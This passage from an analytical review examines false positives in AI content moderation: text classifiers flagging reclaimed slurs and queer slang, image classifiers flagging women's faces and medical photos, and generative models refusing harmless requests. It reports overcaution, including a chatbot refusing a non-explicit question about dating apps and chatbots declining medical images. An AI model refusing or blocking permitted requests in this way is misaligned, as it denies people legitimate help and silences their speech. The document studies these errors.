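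Such an experiment would depend on rewrites that keep the original tone, which is difficult with jokes and insults. It also couldn't show which label is right when annotators disagree. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested an automated version to correct training data. A language model rewrote tweets that annotators had labelled toxic, and the researchers changed the label if a classifier classified the rewrite as harmless. Software both rewrote and classified the tweets, so the result can't show how people would have labelled the two versions.

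The same approach would suit sexual content, which these studies barely address. None of the five labels that Goyal and colleagues used covers it. Sap and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to identify sexual content and innuendo, but they report no results for that question in their paper. A comparable experiment could show several groups of annotators the same photograph of a bare chest, give each group a different caption describing the person as a man, a woman or a patient recovering from surgery, and measure how often each group called the photograph sexual.

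## Reclaimed slurs and queer speech judged by the communities concerned

A lesbian who posts "see you at the dyke bar tonight" is making plans with friends, but a stranger who shouts "dyke" at her in the street is insulting her. Members of a group can reclaim a slur because people who know they are members don't suspect them of contempt. Outsiders get much less benefit of the doubt, except perhaps when they quote or discuss the word.

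A classifier usually receives only the text of a post, without information about who wrote it, who it was for or what the writer intended. General crowdworkers also lack this information and may not know the slang. Several research groups have therefore recruited annotators from the communities that use the language.

An earlier study, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021), compared whole accounts without using annotators. It used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens, and the tool rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers point to "mock impoliteness", the friendly trading of insults that LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility.

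Perspective measures rudeness, so a drag queen who swears at her friends can easily score higher than a racist who writes politely. The comparison combines two faults, high scores for harmless tweets and low scores for hateful ones. The accounts also differ in almost every other way, so the result can't show how much of the gap came from slurs, swearing or mock insults.

### The same post with a different author

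Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, varied the author while keeping the post the same. They started with tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and selected those that used a slur without apparent contempt but were rated highly toxic by Detoxify. They replaced each slur with a gap to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight different slurs for LGBTQ people to create a dataset called QueerReclaimLex.

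Six transgender or non-binary annotators rated the posts, with two assigned to each post. They rated each post twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the author did not. They judged 15.5% of posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

The annotators' instructions explain part of that gap. The researchers' definition counts pejorative use of a slur as harmful only when an outsider does it, while a member's post counts as harmful only if it threatens someone or defends an oppressive system. But the annotators still had to decide whether an outsider's use was pejorative, and they were more lenient when the outsider was quoting someone or objecting to the slur.

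Dorn and colleagues then tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They looked separately at 464 posts whose wording suggested that the author was a member, for example because it said "us". No model scored above 0.24 on F1, which is calculated as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The published recall figures imply that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, so even a modest number of false positives brings precision and F1 close to zero. The last column below gives approximate false positive rates calculated from the published precision, recall and F1.

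| System | Harmful posts caught, of 15 | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 5% | about 57% |
| Llama 2 | 13 | 6% | about 47% |
| Detoxify | 9 | 4% | about 45% |
| Mistral | 11 | 8% | about 27% |
| Perspective | 7 | 8% | about 19% |
| Llama 2, told the author's group and given examples | 11 | 14% | about 15% |
| Mistral, told the author's group and given examples | 5 | 19% | about 5% |

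The system with the best F1, in the last row, wrongly flagged only about one harmless post in twenty, but it missed two thirds of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless posts. All the false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary queer posts, because the researchers chose tweets that one classifier had already rated as toxic.

The language models relied heavily on the slur itself. Without information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' ratings.

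Telling GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the author's group and giving them four worked examples raised their precision across all members' posts, from 18% to 31% for GPT-3.5 and from 19% to 40% for Llama 2, but most of their flags on these posts were still wrong. On outsiders' posts, Llama 2 then caught 81% of the harmful ones, up from 54%, while GPT-3.5 caught 53%, down from 64%. Perspective and Detoxify missed more than half of those harmful posts.

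### Slang beyond slurs

Much queer slang contains no slur. For *SLAyiNG* (2025, revised 2026), Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues collected 3,405 harmless sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, which together use more than 500 slang terms. They ran two classifiers on the sentences with a threshold of 0.5. One, which flagged 7.81% of them, was a filter used to remove hateful material from Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. The other, a version of HateBERT trained to detect implied hate, flagged 31.16%.

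Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but some other terms scored just as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", which come from a drag culture with Black and Latino roots. The classifiers also gave high scores to "cunty", which is praise in queer slang. The researchers suspect the models treated it as the ordinary misogynistic insult.

One researcher labelled most of the sentences alone, but 33 volunteers checked a sample covering 12% of the data and rarely called a sentence harmful when the researcher had called it harmless. The public dataset leaves out 121 sentences, apparently by group members, that the researchers couldn't confidently call harmless, so it contains few of the hardest cases. The researchers compared the sentences with standard English versions when testing language models, but they report no such comparison for the toxicity classifiers,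 so we can't tell how much of HateBERT's 31% is due to the slang.

Veloso and colleagues also built a test of 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences, which shows how much abuse each classifier misses. The rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier | Harmless sentences flagged | Harmful sentences missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dolma's filter | 6% | 71% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen | 12% | 45% |
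| Detoxify | 13% | 45% |
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 31% | 20% |

HateBERT flags the most harmless queer slang of the four filters, but it also has the best F1, at 0.76, so a company that chose its filter by F1 would pick it.

### Disagreement within each community

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked whether members of a group agree about reclaimed slurs. They collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, "bitch" and an anti-gay slur beginning with f. Black annotators judged the first set, women the second and LGBTQ people the third. Each annotator said whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first supposing the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't.

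The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| | F-slur | "Bitch" | N-word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| "Report it", author a member | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| "Report it", author an outsider | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Alpha, author a member | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Alpha, author an outsider | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

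Knowing the author's group lowered the share of "report it" answers for all three words, but annotators were still far from agreeing. Two in five answers about "bitch" still favoured reporting, so annotators did not treat membership as permission to say anything.

Some of the disagreement came from people's personal experiences. One trans interviewee didn't use the f-slur because it seemed to belong to gay men who aren't trans, rather than to the whole LGBTQ community. Other disagreements were about what a post meant. Two annotators read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one connected it with Beyoncé. More context would help with misunderstandings like this, but not with the trans interviewee's objection.

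The study is small, and its annotators came from networks of AI researchers, so the percentages are weak evidence about Black people, women or LGBTQ people in general. The annotators also received no training and gave their personal views. Clearer instructions seem to raise agreement. In the pilot for SLAyiNG, average agreement on whether a sentence was harmful rose from 78% to 88% after the annotators discussed their differences and refined the guidelines. Dorn and colleagues' annotators worked from a detailed definition and agreed on 83% of posts by supposed members. A written policy can therefore settle some disputes, although people who dislike the policy may agree only on what it means.

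Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's identity-attack score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted it reported. For the n-word, the gap averaged 0.42 for posts by Black authors and 0.14 for posts by others. Perspective gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40, in effect scoring them as if Black people never used it. The gap for "bitch" was slightly smaller for posts by women (0.18) than for posts by others (0.22), and for the f-slur the two gaps were almost equal.

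### Eight newer systems on the same posts

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same 300 posts to test eight possible replacements for Perspective. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI. The other four were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, and WildLlama.

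The researchers labeled each post reclaimed or derogatory by majority vote of its annotators, then measured each system's agreement with that label using Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance agreement. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three words. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, for which only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. Systems built for moderation did not perform consistently better or worse than the others.

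These figures make the systems look worse than they should, because the annotators hardly agreed with each other. Their alpha on whether a use was reclaimed at all was 0.10 for the f-slur, 0.21 for "bitch" and −0.03 for the n-word. No system could reliably match a majority label that might have been different with six other annotators.

The annotators and the language models also answered different questions. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the models didn't mention the author. A model that called a post derogatory may have been treating the author as an outsider.

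WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its flags barely distinguished the two. It was designed to check requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and Chance and Chang caution that their test doesn't show how well it does that job. Still, a platform that used it to remove social media posts would take down every reclaimed use in this sample.

Such flags are errors under some systems' own policies but not clearly under others. Llama Guard's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which a term of affection between friends doesn't do. Yet Llama Guard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-slur at high rates, nearly always as hate, so those flags are errors under its own definition. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A friendly use of the n-word could fall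 under either clause, so the policy itself may be at fault.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Newer models may be better at recognising a song lyric or a joke, which would remove some of the errors. They still can't tell an author's identity from a post that gives no clue to it.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang also tested whether better instructions would help. Platforms increasingly use such instructions to give a model their whole policy. The longer prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparagement. It also told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the definitions from that of the assumption. Llama Guard and WildGuard don't accept such instructions, so the researchers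 couldn't adjust those two models.

The longer prompt brought GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's system closer to the annotators. It made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse, and more of the labels they changed were wrong than right. The models' explanations began repeating words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", whichever label they chose. On the harder task of picking which of eight contexts a slur appeared in, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41%, while WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5%. Random guessing would average 12.5%.

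ShieldGemma returns only a probability that a post violates its policy, so the researchers added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 here measures how well a system identifies reclaimed posts, whereas Dorn and colleagues used it to measure how well a system identifies harmful ones.

A filter that chose posts at random could make the same gain, so the gain may not reflect better judgement. Suppose 59 of 100 posts are reclaimed, about the share in this dataset, and a filter leaves up about 35% of posts at random.

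| | Reclaimed posts left up, of 59 | Derogatory posts left up, of 41 | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random filter, strict | 21 | 14 | 0.45 |
| Random filter, lenient | 41 | 28 | 0.64 |
| No filter | 59 | 41 | 0.74 |

The random filter reaches 0.64 only because it leaves up twice as many posts, including twice as many derogatory ones. Using no filter would score higher than ShieldGemma did.

ShieldGemma's scores changed in a similar way. The added sentence lowered the average violation probability by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A post whose score drops by 0.13 goes from flagged to unflagged only if it started between 0.50 and 0.63, so the gain came from borderline posts. The larger overall drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the effect was slightly selective. But for the n-word the two drops were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for "bitch" the scores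 of derogatory posts dropped more. A platform could have got much the same result by raising its threshold, with the same risk of leaving more abuse online.

### Setting a rule when members disagree

If members of a group disagree about a post, there is no single correct label, and a classifier's false positive rate depends on whose judgement the auditor uses. If two of six annotators want a post reported, flagging it is an error by majority vote, but two of the people the rule is supposed to protect would call the flag correct. An audit could avoid this by counting only posts on which everyone agrees. In the IYKYK data, however, only 11 to 13% of posts had unanimous judgements on whether the slur was reclaimed, which leaves roughly a dozen posts for each slur.

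A platform also has to act without knowing who the author is. Dorn and colleagues' ratings can illustrate the problem. If a share *q* of the people who post such sentences are members of the group, the chance that a given post is harmful is

0.155*q* + 0.824(1 − *q*).

A platform with a threshold of 0.5 should leave these posts up if more than about 48% of the authors are members. With a threshold of 0.2, the figure rises to about 93%. With a threshold of 0.05, the platform should flag the posts even if every author is a member. The percentages depend on an unusual set of tweets and shouldn't guide a real policy, but they show why a cautious platform can remove a community's own speech even if its classifier is well calibrated.

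A more lenient rule for people who say they belong to the community would also spare abusers who claim membership. A more lenient threshold for certain hashtags would have the same problem. Members can also abuse each other. Dorn and colleagues found that their annotators were more likely to call a member's post harmful when the author applied the slur to other people.

Chance and colleagues reject the alternative of having platforms try to predict authors' race or sexuality from their profiles and contacts. They argue that this would support surveillance, and that a wrong guess or a leak could harm a closeted user far more than a deleted post would.

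A platform can see some context without guessing anyone's identity, such as whether two people follow each other, whether they have joked in the same way before, and whether the person addressed replied with a laugh or reported the post. None of these studies gave annotators or models this context, so its value is untested. It would presumably help most with banter between friends and least with posts addressed to nobody in particular.

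Chance and Chang recommend human review for language whose meaning depends on the speaker, and want the communities to help write the rules. Reviewers who know the slang would probably catch mistakes such as treating "drag family" as abuse. They would still disagree about many slurs, so the platform would have to decide how many community members must object before it removes a post that other members consider harmless.

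## Tests of image classifiers on women's bodies, breastfeeding and medical pictures

Text filters can learn to associate the word "gay" with abuse because the two often appear together in training data. Image classifiers can make a similar mistake with bare skin, a pose or a woman's face, which are common in pornography but also appear in pictures of swimmers, nursing mothers and patients.

### From pixels to a score

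*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) describes early nudity filters that picked out the skin-coloured pixels in a picture and judged it by their share of the total. Unusual lighting and differences in skin colour caused errors. The filters also tended to flag pictures of people in bikinis, especially larger people.

Researchers still use skin area as a rough measure. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) applies this formula to AI-generated images:

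skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair),

where each term is an area in pixels. Suppose a woman in a bikini is 70% body skin, 5% face, 20% clothes and 5% hair, which gives 0.70. A man in swimming trunks might come to 0.75. A filter that measured only skin would therefore flag him first, so skin area alone can't explain why a classifier would flag women more often.

Modern classifiers learn for themselves what to look for. A neural network converts the pixels into a list of numbers, *x*, that respond to patterns such as skin texture or the shape of a face. In a simple design, the last step combines them into a score:

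score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)),

where *w* contains a weight for each number in the list and *b* is a constant. Training increases the weight of anything that helps separate the pictures labelled NSFW from the rest, whether or not it has anything to do with sex. Suppose 80% of the NSFW training pictures and 40% of the harmless ones show a woman's face. Other things being equal, the odds that a picture is NSFW are then six times as high with a woman's face as without one, so a photograph that would have scored 0.2 without the face scores 0.6 with it.

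### Three classifiers on ordinary photographs

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) is the most detailed test of this kind. It tested three classifiers that researchers had used to filter image collections or AI-generated pictures. NSFW-CNN sorts pictures into five classes and flags those that score above 0.7 for "porn". The other two use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers. CLIP-classifier adds a small network trained on about 242,000 pictures from the web. CLIP-distance, the safety checker in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, had no such training and flags any picture that is too similar to one of 17 undisclosed concepts.

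Leu and colleagues ran the classifiers on two existing collections, GCC, which has captioned pictures gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, which shows common objects in context. Annotators had already labeled the apparent gender and skin tone of people in the pictures. The researchers kept only pictures in which everyone had the same label, which left about 11,000 to 12,000 in each collection for the gender comparison. They assumed that all the pictures were harmless, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

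| Classifier and collection | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSFW-CNN, GCC | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| NSFW-CNN, MSCOCO | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier, GCC | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| CLIP-classifier, MSCOCO | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| CLIP-distance, GCC | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| CLIP-distance, MSCOCO | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

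CLIP-classifier flagged nearly one in five GCC pictures of women, 28 times its rate for pictures of men. On a control set of 11,685 pictures without people, it flagged one. CLIP-distance had almost no gender gap on MSCOCO, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

The study assumed that every picture was harmless, which is a weakness. GCC comes from the open web, and Leu and colleagues describe some of the flagged pictures as having "a more sexually explicit tone". If women in GCC wore lingerie more often than men, clothing would account for part of the gap. But the researchers looked through the flagged pictures and found most of the women doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. On MSCOCO, CLIP-classifier still flagged women more than six times as often as men.

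All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, in both collections. This doesn't fit a simple account in which filters make more mistakes about more marginalised groups. The darker-skinned samples were small, and NSFW-CNN's rate of 0.1% on GCC is one picture out of 1,048. But CLIP-classifier's gap on GCC is too large to be chance, since it flagged about 720 of 8,607 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 20 of 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people.

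A difference in the share of women could explain some of the gap between skin tones, and the researchers don't break the results down by gender and skin tone together to rule this out. But for gender to explain all of CLIP-classifier's gap on GCC, women would have to make up about 43% of the pictures of lighter-skinned people and only 7% of those of darker-skinned people, which seems unlikely. The pornography in the training data may also have shown mostly light-skinned people. In that case, the classifier might miss more pornography showing dark-skinned people, which would harm those whose intimate pictures were posted without consent. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how much pornography the classifier missed, partly because of the ethical problems of downloading and keeping it.

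GCC also had labels for apparent age.

| Apparent age | Pictures | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–14 | 745 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 15–29 | 2,535 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| 30–64 | 2,980 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 65 or over | 223 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

Many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy, so bare skin probably played a part. But bare skin can't fully explain the results of CLIP-classifier, which flagged people aged 15 to 29 ten times as often as children.

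### What the pixel maps showed

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of a picture produced a flag. For the two CLIP-based classifiers, they hid random patches of the picture and recorded how the output changed. If hiding a face lowers the score a lot, the face must have contributed to it.

The face was the most important area in nearly every CLIP-classifier map. In one picture, the map centred on a woman's face even though the man beside her was wearing much less. NSFW-CNN's maps, which the researchers made with a different method, highlighted hands, women's faces and people eating. CLIP-distance also responded to women's faces, though less strongly, and to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

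These maps are good evidence that the classifiers relied on cues that aren't sexual. They are less useful for estimating how often this happened, because the paper presents selected examples and no counts. The maps also can't distinguish between possible reasons for a flag. When NSFW-CNN flags a woman eating, it may have learned to associate open mouths with sex, or it may be responding to the close-up view of a face.

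### Two investigations by journalists

In 2023 the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested commercial image classifiers for the Guardian. They used hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involved partial nudity, according to the news site Al Bawaba. *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, from the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes the best-known comparison, in which Microsoft's classifier gave Mauro's photograph of himself, shirtless in long trousers, a "raciness" score of 22%. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%.

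Microsoft's classifier also rated a pregnant woman's belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence, according to the women's site Her Circle. The Story Exchange reports a score of 96% for a picture of two women in underwear. According to GIJN, the algorithms also rated women's health explainers as suggestive.

The bra comparison rules out nudity as the cause of the higher score, because the same man appeared in both pictures and the bra covered some of his skin. But it doesn't show whether the classifier reacted to women or to underwear, because the trousers in the first picture weren't underwear. A third picture with a sports top or a bandage of the same size would have been useful.

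A few striking pairs also can't establish a false positive rate, because journalists naturally publish the worst results. A high score isn't necessarily an error under the vendor's own definition, either. A picture of people in underwear may well count as "racy", though that label is much harder to justify for a pregnant belly. Whether a picture scoring 97% would be "severely suppressed", as GIJN writes, depends on how a platform uses the score.

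The German broadcaster DW analysed over 20,000 images and websites for *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021). It used Google's SafeSearch, an image classifier, to count the racy pictures among search results for women of different nationalities. The share was over 40% for Brazilian and Dominican women, 5% for Germans and 4% for Americans. Searching for "Brazilian women" in English produced 41 racy pictures out of 100, while the same phrase in Portuguese produced 9.

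These figures describe Google's search results more than its classifier's mistakes. DW reviewed every picture that SafeSearch marked as racy and judged the results usable, but it doesn't report a similar check of the unmarked ones. The findings still matter for classifiers, because anyone who gathered training pictures through English-language searches would collect a very sexualised sample of Brazilian women.

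### Missed nudity

Riccio and colleagues measured how often three classifiers wrongly flagged safe pictures and how often they missed pornography. They tested them on 143 contemporary artworks that social media and other online services had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They counted all the art as safe.

| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography missed |
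|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 27.8% |

Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged the least art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive about nudity in general and no better at recognising art.

The WikiArt pictures allow a fairer comparison of women and men than GCC does, because everyone in them is meant to be nude. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of each. These gaps are far smaller than CLIP-classifier's. The comparison is loose because the classifiers differ, but it suggests that a woman's body may affect the result most when she is dressed and the picture gives the classifier little other evidence.

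A later test of NudeNet gave almost the opposite result. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, found that NudeNet missed between 43% and 50% of nude pictures, depending on the pictures' source. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged less than 1% of pictures without nudity. Liu and colleagues used the version that detects exposed body parts, whereas Riccio and colleagues had used one that rates the whole picture as safe or unsafe, and tested it on pornography. Liu and colleagues also counted a bare male chest as nudity, so their results don't apply to a platform that allows shirtless men.

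The definition of an error matters even more for art. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs often failed to flag AI-generated nudity in an artistic style. They counted these results as misses because their definition of sexual content applied regardless of style, whereas Riccio and colleagues would have counted them as correct.

### Vision-language models as moderators

Most of these classifiers are several years old, and vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, are now replacing some of them. In tests by Qu and colleagues, GPT-4V had an F1 score of 0.85 on sexual images, compared with 0.62 for NudeNet. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe".

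Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VModA*, describe a model that declined to say whether a picture broke a rule against pornography. If a platform treats such refusals as flags, a cautious model will produce false alarms on medical nudity, but if it lets the pictures through, some pornography will get through too. Bao and colleagues also found that the models overlooked small details and misread sexual innuendo.

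In 2026 Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, a vision-language model built for safety checks, on Bluesky posts. Using its own list of categories, the model flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations, none of which broke the rules, and missed 58% of the violations in a random sample of posts. When given Bluesky's policy, it wrongly flagged about 4% of the verified organisations' posts and missed 50% of the violations in the random sample. Bluesky's existing moderation system wrongly flagged no posts in either group, but missed 88% of the violations in the random sample.

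The better models in that study still disagreed about how sexual a picture was. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 often labelled posts "porn" that Google's Gemma 4 labelled only "sexual" under the same policy. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and preferred Gemma's label 89% of the time. The error rates combine every kind of harm, and the researchers didn't test for bias, so the study doesn't show whether newer models have a smaller gender gap.

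### Breastfeeding, medical pictures and trans bodies

There seems to be no published error rate for breastfeeding photographs, for older classifiers or vision-language models. Companies have admitted individual mistakes, but these don't show how common mistakes are. A useful test wouldn't need to be large. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of breastfeeding photographs, estimates from a random sample of 400 would usually fall between about 3% and 7%.

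The evidence on medical pictures is also thin. *An Exploratory Study* tested four chatbots on 16 urological images in May 2025. Gemini declined to interpret any of them and Copilot declined four, while ChatGPT and Grok answered every time. The researchers attribute the refusals to the companies' moderation policies. But the chatbots may have refused because the companies don't want them to give diagnoses, not because they mistook the images for pornography. The researchers also asked each chatbot about each image only once, and the products have changed since.

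None of these tests gives an error rate for trans people or for chests after surgery. Leu and colleagues come closest. The classifiers flagged few men, and they observed that many of those men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. But they didn't count how many did, and they didn't know how anyone in the pictures identified.

A filter could also flag a chest after surgery because of its scars. *SafeVision* (2025), a research project on image moderation, has a "Woman Breast" class for all pictures of naked female breasts, which would include breastfeeding, and a separate "Grotesque" class that covers "images of ugly scars". A photograph of a chest after a mastectomy could therefore fall outside the first class and still be flagged under the second. This risk comes from the written definitions, and only testing the model on such photographs would show whether it happens.

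*Performing Profiling* (Pold, 2024) describes an experiment by the Danish artist Ada Ada Ada, who has posted bare-chested self-portraits on Instagram every week since November 2021, during her gender transition. She also submits them to commercial services that guess a person's gender. The guesses differed between services and from week to week, and she noticed that long hair seemed to make a guess of "female" more likely.

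In March 2023, Instagram removed some pictures from a series that follows one person through a gender transition, then restored them a week later. By then, the person had been on hormone therapy for more than a year. The series shows how arbitrary a rule about "female nipples" becomes during a transition, but it can't show whether a classifier was responsible for the removals. 404 Media's *When Does Instagram Decide a Nipple Becomes Female?* notes that nobody outside Meta can say whether a person or an automated system flagged the first picture Instagram took down.

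## Filters on the prompts and outputs of generative AI

Instagram could restore the pictures of a gender transition, but when an image generator refuses to make such a picture, there is nothing to restore. The person who asked can still draw it or take a photograph, unless they depend on the generator. A refusal also leaves no public record, so outsiders can't count these errors by looking at what a platform has taken down.

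A generative system can block a request at three points. A prompt filter checks the request before the model produces anything. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. An output filter checks the finished text or image and may withhold it.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gives an example of a model itself refusing a question. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from February 2024, declined to give directions to dating apps for casual sex. The refusal cited an inability to engage with explicit sexual content or promote casual sex, although the question contained nothing explicit.

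Mistakes at the three points add up. If each point wrongly blocks 3% of harmless requests, and the mistakes are unrelated, the whole system blocks 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%, of them. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, which would make the total smaller.

Researchers at the University of Chicago studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and over a thousand Reddit posts about their filters. Users complained that identical requests got different results, that explanations were generic and that appeals, where they existed, were slow.

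### Moderation services on comments and film plots

In the largest test on text, Proebsting and colleagues sent 543,859 conventional texts, such as tweets and comments, and 23,722 "generative AI" texts to five moderation APIs: Perspective, Google's text moderation service, OpenAI's moderation service, the original Llama Guard, and Claude instructed to act as a moderator. Most of the generative texts were human-written summaries of films and television episodes, which stand in for the stories a chatbot might write.

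The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the episode had an equivalent rating. This shortcut is reasonable because a summary is usually milder than the film. But it measures the services against American age ratings, which may be looser than a service's own policy.

The table gives the ratio of each group's false positive rate to the overall rate, for the three services that return a yes-or-no flag.

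| Texts about | OpenAI, conventional | OpenAI, generative | Llama Guard, conventional | Llama Guard, generative | Claude, conventional | Claude, generative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
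| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| White people | 2.04 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Christianity | 1.23 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.28 |

A ratio above 1 is worse than average. Every group can have one, as in OpenAI's generative column, because the overall rate includes texts that aren't about any group. Non-Christian religions are the only subject with a ratio well above 1 in all six columns. LGBT texts have ratios somewhat above 1 in four columns, but texts about men have ratios above 1 in all six.

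Perspective and Google return scores, so the researchers compared median scores for them instead. LGBT texts had the worst result on Perspective, with a ratio of 1.58 on conventional texts, but the ratio for texts about white people was nearly as high, at 1.55. On generative texts, the LGBT ratio was 0.93. A ratio of medians is also weak evidence of blocking, because both medians could be far below a platform's threshold.

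The underlying rates were much lower for stories than for comments. OpenAI's service flagged about 20% of harmless conventional texts and 3% of harmless generative ones, which implies rates of about 5% for LGBT stories and 16% for stories about men. The paper reports a rate of 0.6 for Claude on conventional texts, but that would give a group with a ratio of 1.97 a rate above 100%. The paper's counts for its largest dataset imply a rate of about 32%.

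In a regression that controlled for the other groups, slurs, length and type of text, being about LGBT people roughly doubled a text's odds of a false flag from Llama Guard and raised them by about two thirds for OpenAI. It made no significant difference for Claude. Being about a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds by three to five, depending on the service. Being about straight people didn't raise the odds for any of the three.

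The OpenAI, Llama Guard and Google filters were more likely to treat both LGBT and straight texts as sexual than texts about no group. The "straight" films in the dataset are American romantic comedies that Wikipedia doesn't list as LGBT films, so their plots are presumably full of dating and sex. The result therefore seems to be weak evidence against the idea that filters sexualise only queer people. A fair test would use the same romance twice, once with a man and a woman and once with two men.

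Proebsting and colleagues had some controlled evidence from the 2017 template sentences. OpenAI's service flagged 79 of 7,400 harmless sentences with LGBT terms. This error rate of 1.1% is small, but it was 3.6 times the service's overall rate. The ratio was 1.8 for straight terms and close to zero for every other group. OpenAI had trained the service on templates of this kind, and the training evidently worked less well for words about sexual orientation.

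The odd results for men may come partly from how the researchers assigned texts to groups. In some datasets, a text counted as about men if it contained words such as "prick", so the group includes a lot of swearing. Violent content may explain more of them. When the researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring generative texts for each service, violence was the most common theme for four of the five. Half of OpenAI's 50 involved sexual content. Perspective gave a high score to a text about Peppa Pig and her brother dressing up as their parents.

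### Requests for pictures

Image generators refuse far more often than these text services do, at least on sensitive subjects. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) tested 161 prompts in mid-2024 on five models: Midjourney, DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and three models from Stability AI. The models censored 24.17% of the 805 attempts.

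| Request | What the five models did |
|---|---|
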